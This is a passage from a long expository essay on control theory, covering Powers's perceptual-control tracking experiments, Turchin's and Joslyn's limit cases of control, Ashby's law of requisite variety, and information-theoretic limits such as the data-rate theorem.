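Powers's 1978 experiments tested both approximations. A practised subject sat in front of a screen and held a control stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer added the position of the stick to a smoothly varying random number and placed the cursor at the sum. The random number was the disturbance, so y = a + d was true by construction. The subject could see the cursor but could not sense the disturbance directly. In the first experiment, the subject had to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots for about a minute.

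The cursor strayed by about 2 per cent of full scale, and the stick's movements mirrored the disturbance. Powers estimated a gain of at least 30 for most practised subjects. The correlation between stick and disturbance was negative, normally with a magnitude above .99, and Powers himself often reached .998. The cursor's correlation with either of them was normally below .1.

The low correlation between cursor and stick is surprising because the cursor was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance. A conventional analysis would have dismissed the cursor as irrelevant to what the hand was doing. The simple rule a = G(g − p) doesn't explain the low correlation, because under it stick and cursor would move in strict proportion and correlate perfectly. Integral action explains it much better. The stick's speed then depends on the cursor's error, and over a long run a fluctuating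 quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change. Powers's data suggested integral action, although he didn't try to determine the exact rule.

In the second experiment the subject chose where to hold the cursor, and the results were just as good. This is evidence that the goal was in the subject and not in the apparatus. In the third, the subject moved the cursor in a slow rhythm. When the disturbance began, the rhythm on the screen continued while the movements of the stick became irregular. (Powers judged the rhythm by eye, which he admitted was not good enough for serious work.)

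The fourth experiment changed the connection between stick and cursor, so that the same movement of the stick had three times as much effect at the edge of the screen as in the middle. Most subjects noticed nothing, and the error stayed at about 2 per cent. But a graph of stick against disturbance was now a curve, the inverse of the function Powers had programmed into the computer. Someone who took the disturbance for a stimulus and the movement for a response would have mistaken a property of the apparatus for a law about people. Powers called this mistake the behavioural illusion. In a more extreme version, the stick worked backwards near the middle of the screen. Some subjects complained that it was broken, but they learned to jump across the region of positive feedback to the next stable point.

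### Finding out what someone controls

The fifth experiment used four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other, and the subject picked one to hold still. An onlooker could then work out which cursor the subject had picked by using what Powers called the test for the controlled quantity.

The test compares how much a variable moves with how much it would move if nobody were controlling it. Suppose the stick and the disturbance each have a variance of 100. If they were independent, the cursor's variance would be their sum, 200. If the observed variance is close to 200, the subject is probably not controlling that cursor, but if it is 5, the stick must be cancelling the disturbance. Powers expressed this comparison as a stability factor, which is zero when the observed and expected variances are equal and negative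 when the observed variance is smaller. The factor was typically between −4 and −9 for controlled cursors, and close to zero for uncontrolled ones in ten-minute runs.

The second part of the test is to block the subject's view. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject could no longer control it, while covering the other three had no effect. This check is needed because a variable can stay steady as a side effect of the subject controlling something else.

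The sixth experiment used the same four cursors, but the subject had to hold some relation among them constant. For example, the subject could keep two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down. Powers counted at least 16 aspects of the display that a subject could control, though only one at a time because the stick moved in only one dimension. The stick affected all of these aspects, and all were on the screen throughout, so the subject must have chosen which one to control.

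Powers did not say how many subjects he tested. He reported typical runs by practised people, and he chose the six experiments from dozens because they worked reliably. They are best read as demonstrations, and Powers himself compared them to those in a physics course.

### Repeating the experiment

A version for home computers, published in BYTE in 1979, had three cursors that moved from side to side. The program had to redraw them at least four times a second.

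Bourbon tested whether a model fitted to one task could predict another (*On the Accuracy and Reliability of Predictions by Perceptual Control Theory*). In 1988, he followed a moving target in eight runs in which only the handle moved the cursor. He used these runs to estimate the constants of Powers's model, then used the model to predict what he would do when a random disturbance also moved the cursor. He was the only participant and repeated the test five years later. In an earlier study, Bourbon and colleagues had studied five people over a year. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (Parker, Tyson and colleagues, 2017) reports that the model's movements correlated at .98 with the real ones in both studies, but notes that the samples were small.

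Parker and colleagues recruited 20 adults. Each did 15 one-minute runs to fit the model, 15 more in the same session to check it and another 15 at least a week later. They used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that moved up and down unpredictably. The model changes its output o at each step of length Δt by:

(Kₒ × delayed error − K_d × o) × Δt

The first term is integral action. The second makes the accumulated output leak away, so the output o settles at Kₒ/K_d times the error, and this ratio is the model's gain. The other two constants are the delay and the goal, which is the distance the person tries to keep between cursor and target.

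The constants differed between people but stayed fairly stable within each person, with a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) between .88 and .98. A model fitted to someone's own runs also predicted that person's later movements better than models fitted to other people did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation of .98, because at high gain a ≈ g − d whatever the details of the controller. Almost any model that tracks well will therefore move its handle much as a person does, and only the small differences between people can show whether it has captured anything about the person.

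Mansell and Huddy (2018), in *The Assessment and Modeling of Perceptual Control*, present the tracking results as a remedy for psychology's replication crisis, because the results hold for each individual and not just for group averages. But part of this success comes from the task itself. Anyone who holds the cursor steady must move the stick against the disturbance, and Powers himself wrote that for an ideal control system no other outcome is possible. The experiments are good evidence that people control the cursor, but much weaker evidence that the same theory explains a friendship or a career. Mansell is also one of Parker's co-authors, so the replications are not fully independent.

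### Objections and replies

In 1961 the engineering psychologist Alphonse Chapanis objected that the control-system model was an oversimplified description of a few restricted aspects of behaviour, and at best an analogy. Powers replied that the analogy ran the other way, because engineers had built the first control systems to take over jobs that people were doing, and had to study human controllers to find out what to imitate. This answers the objection about analogy but does not address whether the model is too simple.

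The theory also conflicted with the idea that rewards strengthen behaviour. Powers considers a rat that must press a lever a fixed number of times for each pellet of food. If the rat is controlling its food supply at 2 pellets a minute, it will press 20 times a minute when each pellet requires 10 presses, and 40 times when it requires 20. One free pellet a minute should halve the pressing, and two should stop it. Powers cites observations that fit, but allows that the prediction would fail on very demanding schedules. In the preface to his collected papers, he blames the theory's poor reception on this conflict, because many scientists relied on reinforcement as their main explanation of behaviour. He may be right about the reception, but that would not be evidence for the theory.

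Engineers who study pilots and drivers use the same mathematics but place the goal differently. Marken explains that in their diagrams the reference signal is outside the person, who only turns a displayed error into a movement. In most tracking tasks this makes no practical difference, because subjects are told what to aim for. It matters if they aim for something slightly different from the instructed goal. Parker and colleagues found that letting the goal vary from person to person improved the model's accuracy, which supports Powers's placement of the goal inside the person.

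*Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2019) states that engineers' most common model of human tracking is valid only for compensatory displays, which show the error alone. In a pursuit display, the target and the cursor move separately, and a person could use the target's movement as feedforward. Parker and colleagues used a pursuit display, but their model uses only the distance between cursor and target as input. *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020) finds that such models simulate individual tracking performance, but calls for more comparisons between models.

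The hardest result for a pure feedback model to explain is that people can follow a target moving in a regular wave without any lag. They do lag behind a target that moves unpredictably, as expected from the delay between eye and hand. Many researchers conclude that the nervous system builds a predictive model of the target. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) offer a simpler explanation in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*. People perceive a moving target as slightly ahead of where it is, so a person who keeps the cursor on the perceived position is aiming a little ahead of the target.

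This reply keeps the feedback loop and moves a little prediction into the representation. A target that repeatedly moves at a steady speed and then reverses without warning would help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who has learned the pattern could turn with the target, while someone who only extrapolates its motion would overshoot at every reversal.

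## What remains when a part is missing

In *Special Cases of Control*, Turchin and Heylighen let components of the scheme shrink to zero. They call the results limit cases, or degenerate cases, and expect each to keep most of the properties of control as long as the other components remain. Mathematicians similarly treat a point as a circle of radius zero, which is harmless because the formulas for circles still hold. The equation for the heated room's temperature also holds when the heater's gain is zero, where it reduces to y = d. But the temperature is no longer regulated, because the heater never acts and the weather alone sets it.

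### A theory about a theory

Turchin's example of perception without action is a metatheory, a theory about another theory. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metalanguage* takes the case of David Hilbert, who wanted a mathematical theory of mathematical proof. Ordinary proofs mix prose with formulas, so the metamathematician translates them into a formal logical language, which turns each proof into a precisely defined object. This translation is the representation. She can then act by checking the mathematician's proofs and perhaps generating new ones by machine. Turchin describes a metatheory as a control system "devoid of action" because the word "metatheory" doesn't imply that anybody takes this step.

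His 1991 version of the example still included the action, because the user of the metalanguage also constructed new sentences and theories. Without the action, only observation is left, and a thermometer would count as a controller of the room, and an astronomer as a controller of a star. The remaining relation also runs in the wrong direction for control, because the theory constrains its representation and nothing constrains the theory. By the 1992 definition, the theory therefore controls the metatheory.

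Joslyn (2001), in *The semiotics of control and modeling relations in complex systems*, offers a better way to classify such cases. He treats measurement as something that control systems and models share. A control system forms a loop through its environment, whereas a model runs in one direction, from measurement to prediction. A metatheory that predicts which proofs will pass a check is a model in this sense. Turchin partly concedes this on his own page, where he adds that control is still present when people use the two languages, so mathematicians still perform the action that the description leaves out.

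### Asleep at the wheel

Blind control is the opposite case, in which perception is absent or far too poor to be useful. In *Blind control*, Turchin (1996) gives the examples of a driver who falls asleep while the engine takes the car into the ditch, and a programmable oven that runs its program whatever state the food is in.

A timer would turn the room heater into a blind controller. Suppose it supplies 30 degrees of warming every night. When the room would otherwise settle at −10 degrees, it reaches exactly 20, but on a milder night, when it would settle at 0, it reaches 30. The oven does better than this because its makers tested the program beforehand, and because one chicken is much like another. Somebody did look at the food, only earlier and in a different kitchen. (Most electric ovens also contain a thermostat, so they are blind to the chicken but not to the temperature of the air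 around it.)

Turchin's dialogue *Epistemology* adds a stranger example, the cosmic rays that cause mutations in genes. The oven's program serves as a kind of goal, but a cosmic ray has neither a goal nor perception, and without either of them "controls" means no more than "causes". The example doesn't even fit Turchin's broad description of control as a limitation of freedom, because random mutations tend to increase a population's genetic variety.

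Blind control also shows that one-way influence achieves little by itself. The road has no effect on the sleeping driver until the car goes into the ditch, so the influence between them is more one-sided than the influence between a heater and a room. The sleeping driver therefore fits Stewart's definition of power, influencing something without being influenced in return, better than any working heater does.

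### The hydrogen molecule

The hardest limit case has both perception and action, but no representation apart from the controlled system itself. *The Harmonic Oscillator as a Control System*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of a hydrogen molecule, which Turchin treats with classical mechanics. The controlled system is two protons a distance x apart. The controller is the electron shell, which holds the protons near an equilibrium distance x₀.

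Suppose that a disturbance gives one of the protons a push. Turchin describes what follows with three equations. He writes p for momentum, but since p is the perception here, q stands for momentum instead, and f for the force:

- dx/dt = q/m (perception)
- f = −k(x − x₀) (information)
- dq/dt = f (action)

In the first equation, the protons' relative momentum changes the distance between them. (The mass m is half that of a proton, because both protons move.) Turchin calls this perception because the shell responds to the distance. In the second equation, the distance determines the force that the shell exerts, which grows with the displacement and points back toward x₀, with k as the stiffness of the bond. In the third, the force changes the momentum, which is the shell's action on the protons. They slow down, stop, come back, overshoot and repeat the cycle.

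The distance x serves as the representation, but it is a property of the protons, and no part of the shell stores x or x₀. Turchin says only that the shell functions as if its goal were to keep x close to x₀. The heater with a soldered resistor had no separate part for its goal, which was built into the circuit, and the shell has no separate part for the representation as well.

The molecule is a poor regulator. Nothing in the three equations removes energy, so a single push leaves the protons oscillating forever with the same amplitude. Turchin accepts this as keeping x close to x₀, provided the push was small enough. But if further pushes arrive at random moments, their energies add up on average, and the typical amplitude grows with the square root of the number of pushes. After 100 equal pushes, the amplitude is typically about ten times what one push would cause. Real molecules can lose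 energy to their neighbours, but Turchin's equations leave that out.

Calling the shell the controller and the protons the controlled system is also mathematically arbitrary. With u for the displacement and w for the momentum, both in suitable units, the equations reduce to du/dt = w and dw/dt = −u. Swapping u and w and changing the sign of one gives the same two equations, so one could equally well call the momentum the representation and say that the molecule tries to keep it near zero. Turchin and Heylighen more or less accept this symmetry, since they class the oscillator with conflict and cooperation among the cases in which control has lost its asymmetry.

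In *Epistemology* Turchin is bolder and calls the molecule "a clear case of regulation". This is hard to reconcile with his account of stability later in the same dialogue. He pictures a stable system as sitting in a crater surrounded by a high ridge. If a large fluctuation throws the system over the ridge, only an agent with enough concentrated energy can bring it back. He calls stability "causal" when such an agent acts automatically, and says that control and regulation produce this kind of stability. The electron shell supplies only the crater, so no agent brings the atoms back once a push has broken the bond. Turchin himself remarks that causal stability is difficult to organise among individual atoms and molecules.

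### Two senses of control

This kind of passive stability is why Joslyn distinguished control in the general sense, which any constraint provides, from control in the stricter sense, which has to survive changing conditions.

He illustrates the general sense with a damped spring, whose motion depends on its mass, stiffness, friction and how it starts. Together, these quantities count as the controller. Once somebody has fixed them, they determine the whole path that the spring or the ball follows to the resting point. Control in the stricter sense would require the resting point to stay the same when the stiffness or friction varied.

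Joslyn also excludes two cases from the stricter sense of control. An isolated object stays the same whatever happens outside it, but the stricter sense requires some interaction between the object and its surroundings. A ball fixed to an immovable pedestal is just as steady, but it has no freedom left to constrain.

Constant activity is also not enough for control. A liquid boils at a steady rate over a steady flame, but the rate changes when somebody turns the flame up or down. A spinning top holds its position by spinning, but the position moves when somebody tilts the table. Joslyn argues that if either were under control in the stricter sense, it would resist the change.

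Joslyn's example of the boiling liquid supports his case less well than he suggests, because whether it counts as control depends on which variable is considered. A higher flame makes water boil faster but hardly changes its temperature, which stays at about 100 degrees at sea level because the extra heat goes into making steam. Joslyn starts from Marken's definition, in which a controlled variable "remains stable in the face of factors that should produce variability". The temperature of the water meets this definition, although the pan contains no sensor and no goal. Joslyn could answer that the water resists only extra heat, and that it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. But a room heater also resists disturbances in only one direction, since it cannot cool the room.

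### A spring and a motor

The spring is a clearer test. If a damped spring has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and a constant force of 5 newtons pushes the mass on it, the mass settles 5/10, or 0.5, metres from its old resting point. By Joslyn's reasoning, the spring doesn't control the mass's position in the stricter sense, because the resting point moved when conditions changed.

Now replace the spring with a motor, a position sensor and a circuit that makes the motor pull with 10 newtons for each metre between the mass and the goal, g. If c is the friction, the mass obeys:

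m × acceleration = −c × velocity − 10(x − g) + push

This is the equation of the spring, with the goal in place of the old resting point. The mass again settles 0.5 metres away, and someone who could see only the mass could not tell whether a spring or a motor was holding it. A spring of 1,000 newtons per metre would hold the mass much better than this motor does, letting it move only 5 millimetres.

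The proportional heater also leaves an error, and Joslyn grants that feedback always leaves some variation. A remaining error therefore doesn't rule something out as a controller. If it did, the heater would be ruled out along with the spring.

Integral action does look different. A motor that keeps pulling harder until the error is gone will return the mass to g, even under a constant push. A passive spring can't do this, because moving the mass back half a metre against 5 newtons takes 2.5 joules and the stretched spring has stored only 1.25. Friction turned the other 1.25 into heat. The motor draws the energy it needs from a battery. But if integral action were required, a proportional heater wouldn't count as a controller.

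### What could separate them

If somebody shifts the sensor by 10 centimetres, the motor will pull the mass toward the wrong place. Nobody can give the spring a false reading, because its pull depends on its actual length. Unlike the hydrogen molecule, the motor has a separate representation, which in practice means a perception that can differ from the variable it stands for.

Like the heater, the motor amplifies a weak signal with power from outside, while the spring can return only the energy put into it. Amplification alone is not enough for control, since a match can burn down a forest without regulating anything. Amplification can also occur without a separate representation. Some small heaters have a ceramic element whose electrical resistance rises steeply above a certain temperature. As the element warms, it draws less current, so it stays near that temperature using power from the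 mains. The element responds directly to its own temperature, so there is no separate sensor that could give a false reading.

Having a goal that can be reset is a poor criterion for control. The spring meets it, because moving the hook at its far end by 10 centimetres moves its resting point by the same distance. The heater with the soldered resistor does not, because only an engineer can change its goal.

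Joslyn's own criterion is that the link from perception to action must be a rule, one of several that were possible, and not a law of nature, which can't be otherwise. His organism has 27 possible rules, and 3 of them keep it at the right temperature. *Epistemology* makes the same distinction, although Turchin doesn't use it to decide what counts as control. He says that in the molecule, the link from distance to force directly manifests a law. In living things, the link works more like a table that pairs each perception with an action. The table varies at random, and creatures with the wrong table die out.

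Joslyn's criterion seems to depend on a separate representation, because somebody, or natural selection, can connect perception and action differently only where the two are distinct. In a circuit, the sensor and the motor can stay as they are while the connection between them changes. Swapping two wires would make the motor push the mass away from the goal. A spring has no wires to swap, because its length and its pull belong to the same piece of metal. This would distinguish the circuit from the spring even though both obey the laws of physics equally strictly and somebody chose the spring too.

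| Case | Can it get a false reading? | Does the reading direct a power supply? | Can one reset the goal? | Can one rewire the response? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen molecule | No | No | No | No |
| Damped spring | No | No | Yes, by moving the hook | No |
| Ceramic heater | No | Yes | No | No |
| Heater with soldered resistor | Yes | Yes | Only by replacing parts | Yes |
| Heater with dial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

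The unfinished list of properties on Principia Cybernetica Web seems to describe similar marks. Besides amplification, it includes the separability of controller and controlled in space and time and the contingency of the link between perception and action. The table divides in the same place whether the test is a possible false reading or a rewirable response, and the ceramic heater falls on the same side as the spring. This grouping is a little uncomfortable because the heater regulates its temperature well and an engineer chose its material for that purpose.

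Joslyn uses this distinction to propose that control in the stricter sense occurs only in living things and in what they build. He asks what it would mean to find a control system on Mars that was neither alive nor built by living things. The boiling water is lifeless and regulates its temperature in a sense. Joslyn can exclude it because physics alone links its temperature to the loss of heat, but then his claim about life depends on the difference between rules and laws. He later relaxed his view of passive stability. On Principia Cybernetica Web in 2001, he and Heylighen counted buffering among the basic methods of regulation, although they compared it to a stable equilibrium.

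### The case for a wide definition

Principia Cybernetica Web acknowledges that its definition of control is "pretty wide" and that most other authors would probably reject some of its cases. The definition is meant to be as universal as possible, so that it can serve as a basic unit for building every more complicated cybernetic system.

Turchin also had a philosophical reason. In *Epistemology* he says that the world is not completely chaotic, and that nineteenth-century science expressed this through deterministic laws. He wants to use the notion of control instead, because it limits freedom without having to abolish it. In this broad sense, a mother controls her child's behaviour when she kisses the child, and mosquitoes control a colonel on holiday in Maine. When his partner suggests choosing another term for so general a concept, Turchin replies that he can't find one.

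Joslyn objects that control systems would then be everywhere, but this may not trouble someone who wants control to be a general feature of the world. Turchin goes further than Joslyn's example of the ball and allows that one can formally treat two independent hydrogen atoms as a molecule with zero binding energy, held together by a practically nonexistent agent.

A more serious difficulty is that the limit cases have little in common. A metatheory is a case of perception without action and a cosmic ray is the reverse, so each resembles a part of the full scheme but not the other. A steering wheel and an engine are both parts of a car, but neither is a limit case of one.

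The wide definition also weakens the theory Turchin designed it for, which describes evolution as a series of metasystem transitions. If an electron shell controls two protons, such a transition takes place whenever two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Turchin accepts this and counts crystallisation as another example. But then the theory comes close to claiming that evolution advances whenever things stick together, which also happens in much chemistry that produces no evolutionary advance. Joslyn suggests requiring control in the stricter sense at each new level. That would probably rule out the Brusselator, a theoretical model of a self-oscillating chemical reaction, and by the same reasoning Turchin's hydrogen molecule.

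## How much the representation must distinguish

A sensor with two readings passes at most one bit about the room to the heater at each step. Ashby imagined a game with a table of outcomes to work out how much such a restriction limits regulation. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The entry where the row and column cross is the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the outcomes to a few acceptable ones whichever row is picked.

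Suppose the unheated room would settle at a whole number of degrees from 9 to 20, depending on the night, which gives 12 possible disturbances. The heater has three settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. Its sensor hangs outdoors, so the agent can choose a setting before the room changes.

| Unheated room | Add 0 | Add 4 | Add 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 12 | 9 to 12 | 13 to 16 | 17 to 20 |
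| 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 | 17 to 20 | 21 to 24 |
| 17 to 20 | 17 to 20 | 21 to 24 | 25 to 28 |

An agent that adds 8 degrees on the four coldest nights, 4 on the middle four and nothing on the mildest four keeps the room at one of four temperatures between 17 and 20 degrees. No other rule could leave fewer possible temperatures.

### Requisite variety

The proof requires that different disturbances give different outcomes under any one response. The room meets this condition, because adding 4 degrees to two different temperatures gives two different temperatures. With 12 nights and only three settings, the agent must use at least one setting on four or more nights, so those nights give at least four different temperatures. In general, n disturbances and m responses leave at least n/m outcomes.

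A poor representation raises the minimum number of outcomes. If the outdoor sensor shows only whether the night is cold or mild, the agent has to treat all cold nights alike and all mild nights alike, so it can use at most two of its three settings. At least one of these groups contains six or more of the twelve nights, so there are at least six outcomes. An uneven split raises the minimum further. For example, if the sensor marks only the four coldest nights as cold, the other eight lead to at least eight outcomes.

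These numbers are minimums, and a real heater may not reach them. A heater with settings of 0, 4 and 8 degrees and a two-way sensor can't get below eight outcomes, however the sensor divides the nights. Reaching six would take a setting of 6 degrees.

Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes. With 12 nights and three settings, 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. The two-way sensor limits the usable responses to two, or 1 bit, which leaves 2.58 bits, or six outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and also put it as "variety can destroy variety".

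A heater that chose its setting by rolling a die would have 1.58 bits of variety and would regulate nothing. Ashby's second proof, which replaces the counts with entropies (average uncertainties in bits), explains why. If the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance once the response is known, then:

H(y) ≥ H(d) − I(d; a)

Ashby wrote the last term as a difference between two entropies, which equals the mutual information between disturbance and action. This mutual information is zero for the die, and it can't exceed the information that the representation carries about the disturbance, because the agent has no other access to the disturbance. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

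One of his exercises applies the law in reverse. A ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of 50 rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Since this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, the gusts, shoals and traffic that threaten it should normally amount to no more than 6.3 bits a second. In another exercise, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second. It needs at most 10 bits a second to tell which are present, and its optic nerve has 100 fibres that each carry 20 bits a second, or 2,000 in total. Enough capacity is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it, since all 2,000 bits could be about the colours of flowers.

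### When the condition fails

Ashby's condition sometimes fails in a way that helps the regulator. Suppose thick walls make the 12 nights come out the same in pairs, so that each temperature appears twice in every column. Three settings could then leave as few as two outcomes. Ashby's more general formula accounts for this by also subtracting log k, where k is the number of times an outcome can repeat in a column. The walls do part of the regulating, so the representation need not distinguish between nights they have made alike.

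This complicates Ashby's remark that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to 1 man-power in terms of regulation. He added that the future would have to test this claim, but he also insisted that the law of requisite variety owes nothing to experiment, since it is a theorem about how entries can be arranged in a table. Both statements can be right if what needs testing is whether a given table fits the case. A dictator's subordinates also observe and respond, so the claim about Hitler depends on whether their responses count as his or as part of the table.

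A changing goal requires more responses but not a finer representation of the disturbance. If the household sometimes wants 17 to 20 degrees and sometimes 21 to 24, the heater needs a fourth setting of 12 degrees, but it still only has to sort the nights into three classes. Ashby treats whoever sets the target as a second input to the regulator, and shows that a perfect regulator gives that person complete control over the outcome. Turchin had set regulation aside as too narrow a notion of control, whereas Ashby sees it as what makes control possible when there are disturbances.

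### Causes and errors

With its sensor outdoors, the heater uses cause control, and moving the sensor indoors would switch it to error control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate their preference for cause control with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, a sensitive recorder in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because the nervous system has already sensed the cold at the skin. Conant and Ashby treat the response to error as only a reserve, and call error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation".

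They leave the proof that error control can't be perfect to an earlier paper by Conant, but Ashby's condition is enough for a short proof. If a heater with only an indoor sensor kept the room at exactly 20 degrees every night from the start, the sensor would give the same reading every night, and the heater would respond the same way every night. But by Ashby's condition, the same response on different nights gives different temperatures, so the room could not have stayed at 20. Integral action is not a counterexample, because the room spends some time at other temperatures before it settles at 20.

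For perfect cause control, the outdoor sensor has to tell all 12 nights apart in a single reading, and the agent needs 12 settings. An indoor sensor with only two readings, "below 20" and "not below 20", can eventually do as well if the agent has those settings and a memory. The agent tries a setting, sees whether the room is still too cold, and rules out about half of the remaining settings. If the weather stays the same during the search, four readings can separate 16 cases, enough for the 12 nights, and after that the room can stay at 20. The law still holds, because the memory of four readings has 16 states and counts as part of the representation.

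Cause control also needs a list of causes, since an outdoor sensor doesn't detect heat from an oven indoors. Joslyn distinguishes between the number of states on a scale and the number of scales. A finer outdoor thermometer adds states, while a switch that reports whether the oven is on adds a scale. Joslyn holds that nobody can identify all possible scales in advance, which is a problem when drawing up the rows of Ashby's table. Control with an indoor thermometer doesn't need the list, because cold air, an oven and a crowd of guests all change the temperature it measures.

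The claim on Principia Cybernetica Web that only feedback stops errors from accumulating is too general for heated rooms, but too weak for unstable systems, where errors multiply. Suppose someone is balancing a broomstick on her palm, and any tilt triples at each step unless she moves her hand. Even if she could anticipate every draught exactly, misjudging the initial tilt by a thousandth of a degree would leave an error of about 59 degrees after ten steps, so she has to keep watching the stick.

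### What one bit is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), asked how much a controller gains by looking at the system before it acts. They measured success by the reduction in the entropy of the system's state, ΔH:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(s; p)

ΔH_closed is the reduction with feedback, and ΔH_open is the best reduction a controller can achieve without observing the state. The last term is the information the controller gathers about the state. They merge the sensor and the actuator into one device, so p here stands for that device's state. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of reduction.

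Their simplest example has two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or swap it. If the states are equally likely, acting without seeing the state removes no uncertainty, because they are still equally likely after a swap. A controller that sees the state can leave the right one alone and swap the wrong one, which removes the full bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gathers 0.53 bits of information about the state and removes the same amount of uncertainty.

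The bound holds because a controller that has taken a reading acts on the states still possible just as a blind controller would. It can reduce the remaining uncertainty by at most ΔH_open, and the rest of the total reduction comes from the reading.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), define ΔH_open as the largest reduction in uncertainty possible without a sensor, from any starting distribution. If ΔH_open covered only the actual starting distribution, a controller could exceed the limit. Suppose that a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups. Lever A moves it from cup 2 to cup 1 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Lever B moves it from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from cup 1 to cup 3, and from cup 2 to cup 4. Pulling either lever blindly reduces the uncertainty by half a bit. A sensor that shows whether the marble is in the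 first two cups or the last two provides one bit, and the right lever then always puts the marble in cup 1. That removes 2 bits, which is more than 0.5 + 1. But lever A removes a full bit when the marble is equally likely to be in cup 1 or 2, so under Touchette and Lloyd's definition the limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

The 2004 paper also shows that a controller can waste information. Suppose the room's temperature varies around the goal with a bell-shaped distribution, and the sensor's random error has the same variance. A reading then provides half a bit of information about the temperature. If the controller corrects for the whole reading, it gains nothing, because it replaces the room's variation with an equal amount of sensor noise. If it corrects for only half the reading, the variance falls by half, which reduces uncertainty about the temperature by exactly half a bit, so the weaker response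 uses all the information the reading provides.

Ashby came close to this bound in 1956. If a fixed response can remove up to K bits by itself, his entropy argument gives H(y) ≥ H(d) − K − I(d; a), with K in place of ΔH_open. Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 definition makes that term depend only on the available actions, not on the starting distribution.

In its basic form, the bound covers a single action by a controller without memory, on a system with finitely many states. Entropy also doesn't measure where the system ends up, so a heater that reliably held the room at 45 degrees would score as well as one that held it at 20. Touchette and Lloyd accept that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions, such as the squared distance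 from a goal.

### A tilt that triples

Regulation usually goes on for many steps, so the number of bits per step matters. Suppose the broomstick's tilt triples at each step, a draught then shifts it by up to half a unit in either direction, and the hand can shift it by any amount. If the tilt lies in a range of width L, a sensor with N readings can narrow the range to L/N. During the step this range triples and the draught widens it by 1, so the new width is 3L/N + 1.

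| Readings, N | Bits per step | Width of the range at successive steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13, and so on without limit |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on without limit |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 1.75, 2.31, 2.73, and so on up to 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1, 1.38, 1.52, 1.57, and so on up to 1.6 |

Three readings are not quite enough, because they offset the tripling but not the draught. Dividing the range unequally doesn't help, since at least one of the N parts must be at least L/N wide. The controller therefore needs to average more than log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per step. Eight bits every five steps, an average of 1.6, are enough, because they distinguish 256 cases while five triplings widen the range by a factor of only 243.

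This is a simple case of the data-rate theorem. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) explains that quantised control can keep an unstable system with one fully observed variable bounded if and only if the data rate exceeds log₂ A bits per step, where A is the factor by which deviations grow each step. Tatikonda and Mitter generalised this to systems with several variables and bounded disturbances by adding up the bits for each direction in which deviations grow. If the tilt triples in one direction and doubles in another, the minimum is 1.58 + 1 = 2.58 bits per step. Directions in which deviations shrink add nothing. The heated room needs no sensor merely to stay within some range, because its deviations die away on their own.

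Nair and Evans allowed disturbances of unlimited size. No controller can keep the system within fixed bounds under such disturbances, so they required only that the average squared deviation stay finite, and they arrived at the same threshold. Their proof that a lower rate fails applies to encoders that send a fixed number of bits at every step.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound leads to the same figure. Each step triples the range of the tilt, and shifting the tilt doesn't narrow that range, so a blind controller loses at least 1.58 bits per step. Feedback has to provide at least that much to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd applied this reasoning to the logistic map, which replaces a number x with rx(1 − x) at each step and can produce chaotic motion. In a simulation with r at 3.7825, their controller held x near an unstable balance point of about 0.7355 by making small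 changes to r. Small deviations grow 1.78 times per step, so the controller needs at least about 0.83 bits per step. It ran from step 50 to step 150, and the instability returned as soon as they switched it off.

The theorem in this form assumes a linear system and a channel that delivers every bit correctly. For noisy channels, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* states the requirement in terms of anytime capacity, which also reflects how quickly the receiver can correct earlier mistakes. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), similar methods can be used to hold a linear system at a point, keep it within a region or stabilise it globally, but for nonlinear systems these are fundamentally different problems.

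Keeping the tilt bounded is a modest aim, and limiting it to a narrower range takes more than the minimum rate. In the table, 2 bits keep the tilt within a range of 4 units, and 3 bits keep it within 1.6.

### The form of the readings

Ashby's law, the entropy bound and the data-rate theorem set a minimum on how much a representation must distinguish, but they don't specify its form. The outdoor sensor could mark its three classes of night with three voltages, three colours or three words. If an engineer swapped two of the marks and changed the agent's rule to match, the room would behave exactly as before. The swap wouldn't change the mutual information either, and the number of bits required by the data-rate theorem doesn't depend on the code used to carry them. None of these results requires a reading to resemble what it stands for, or the controller to have rules for predicting the next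 reading.

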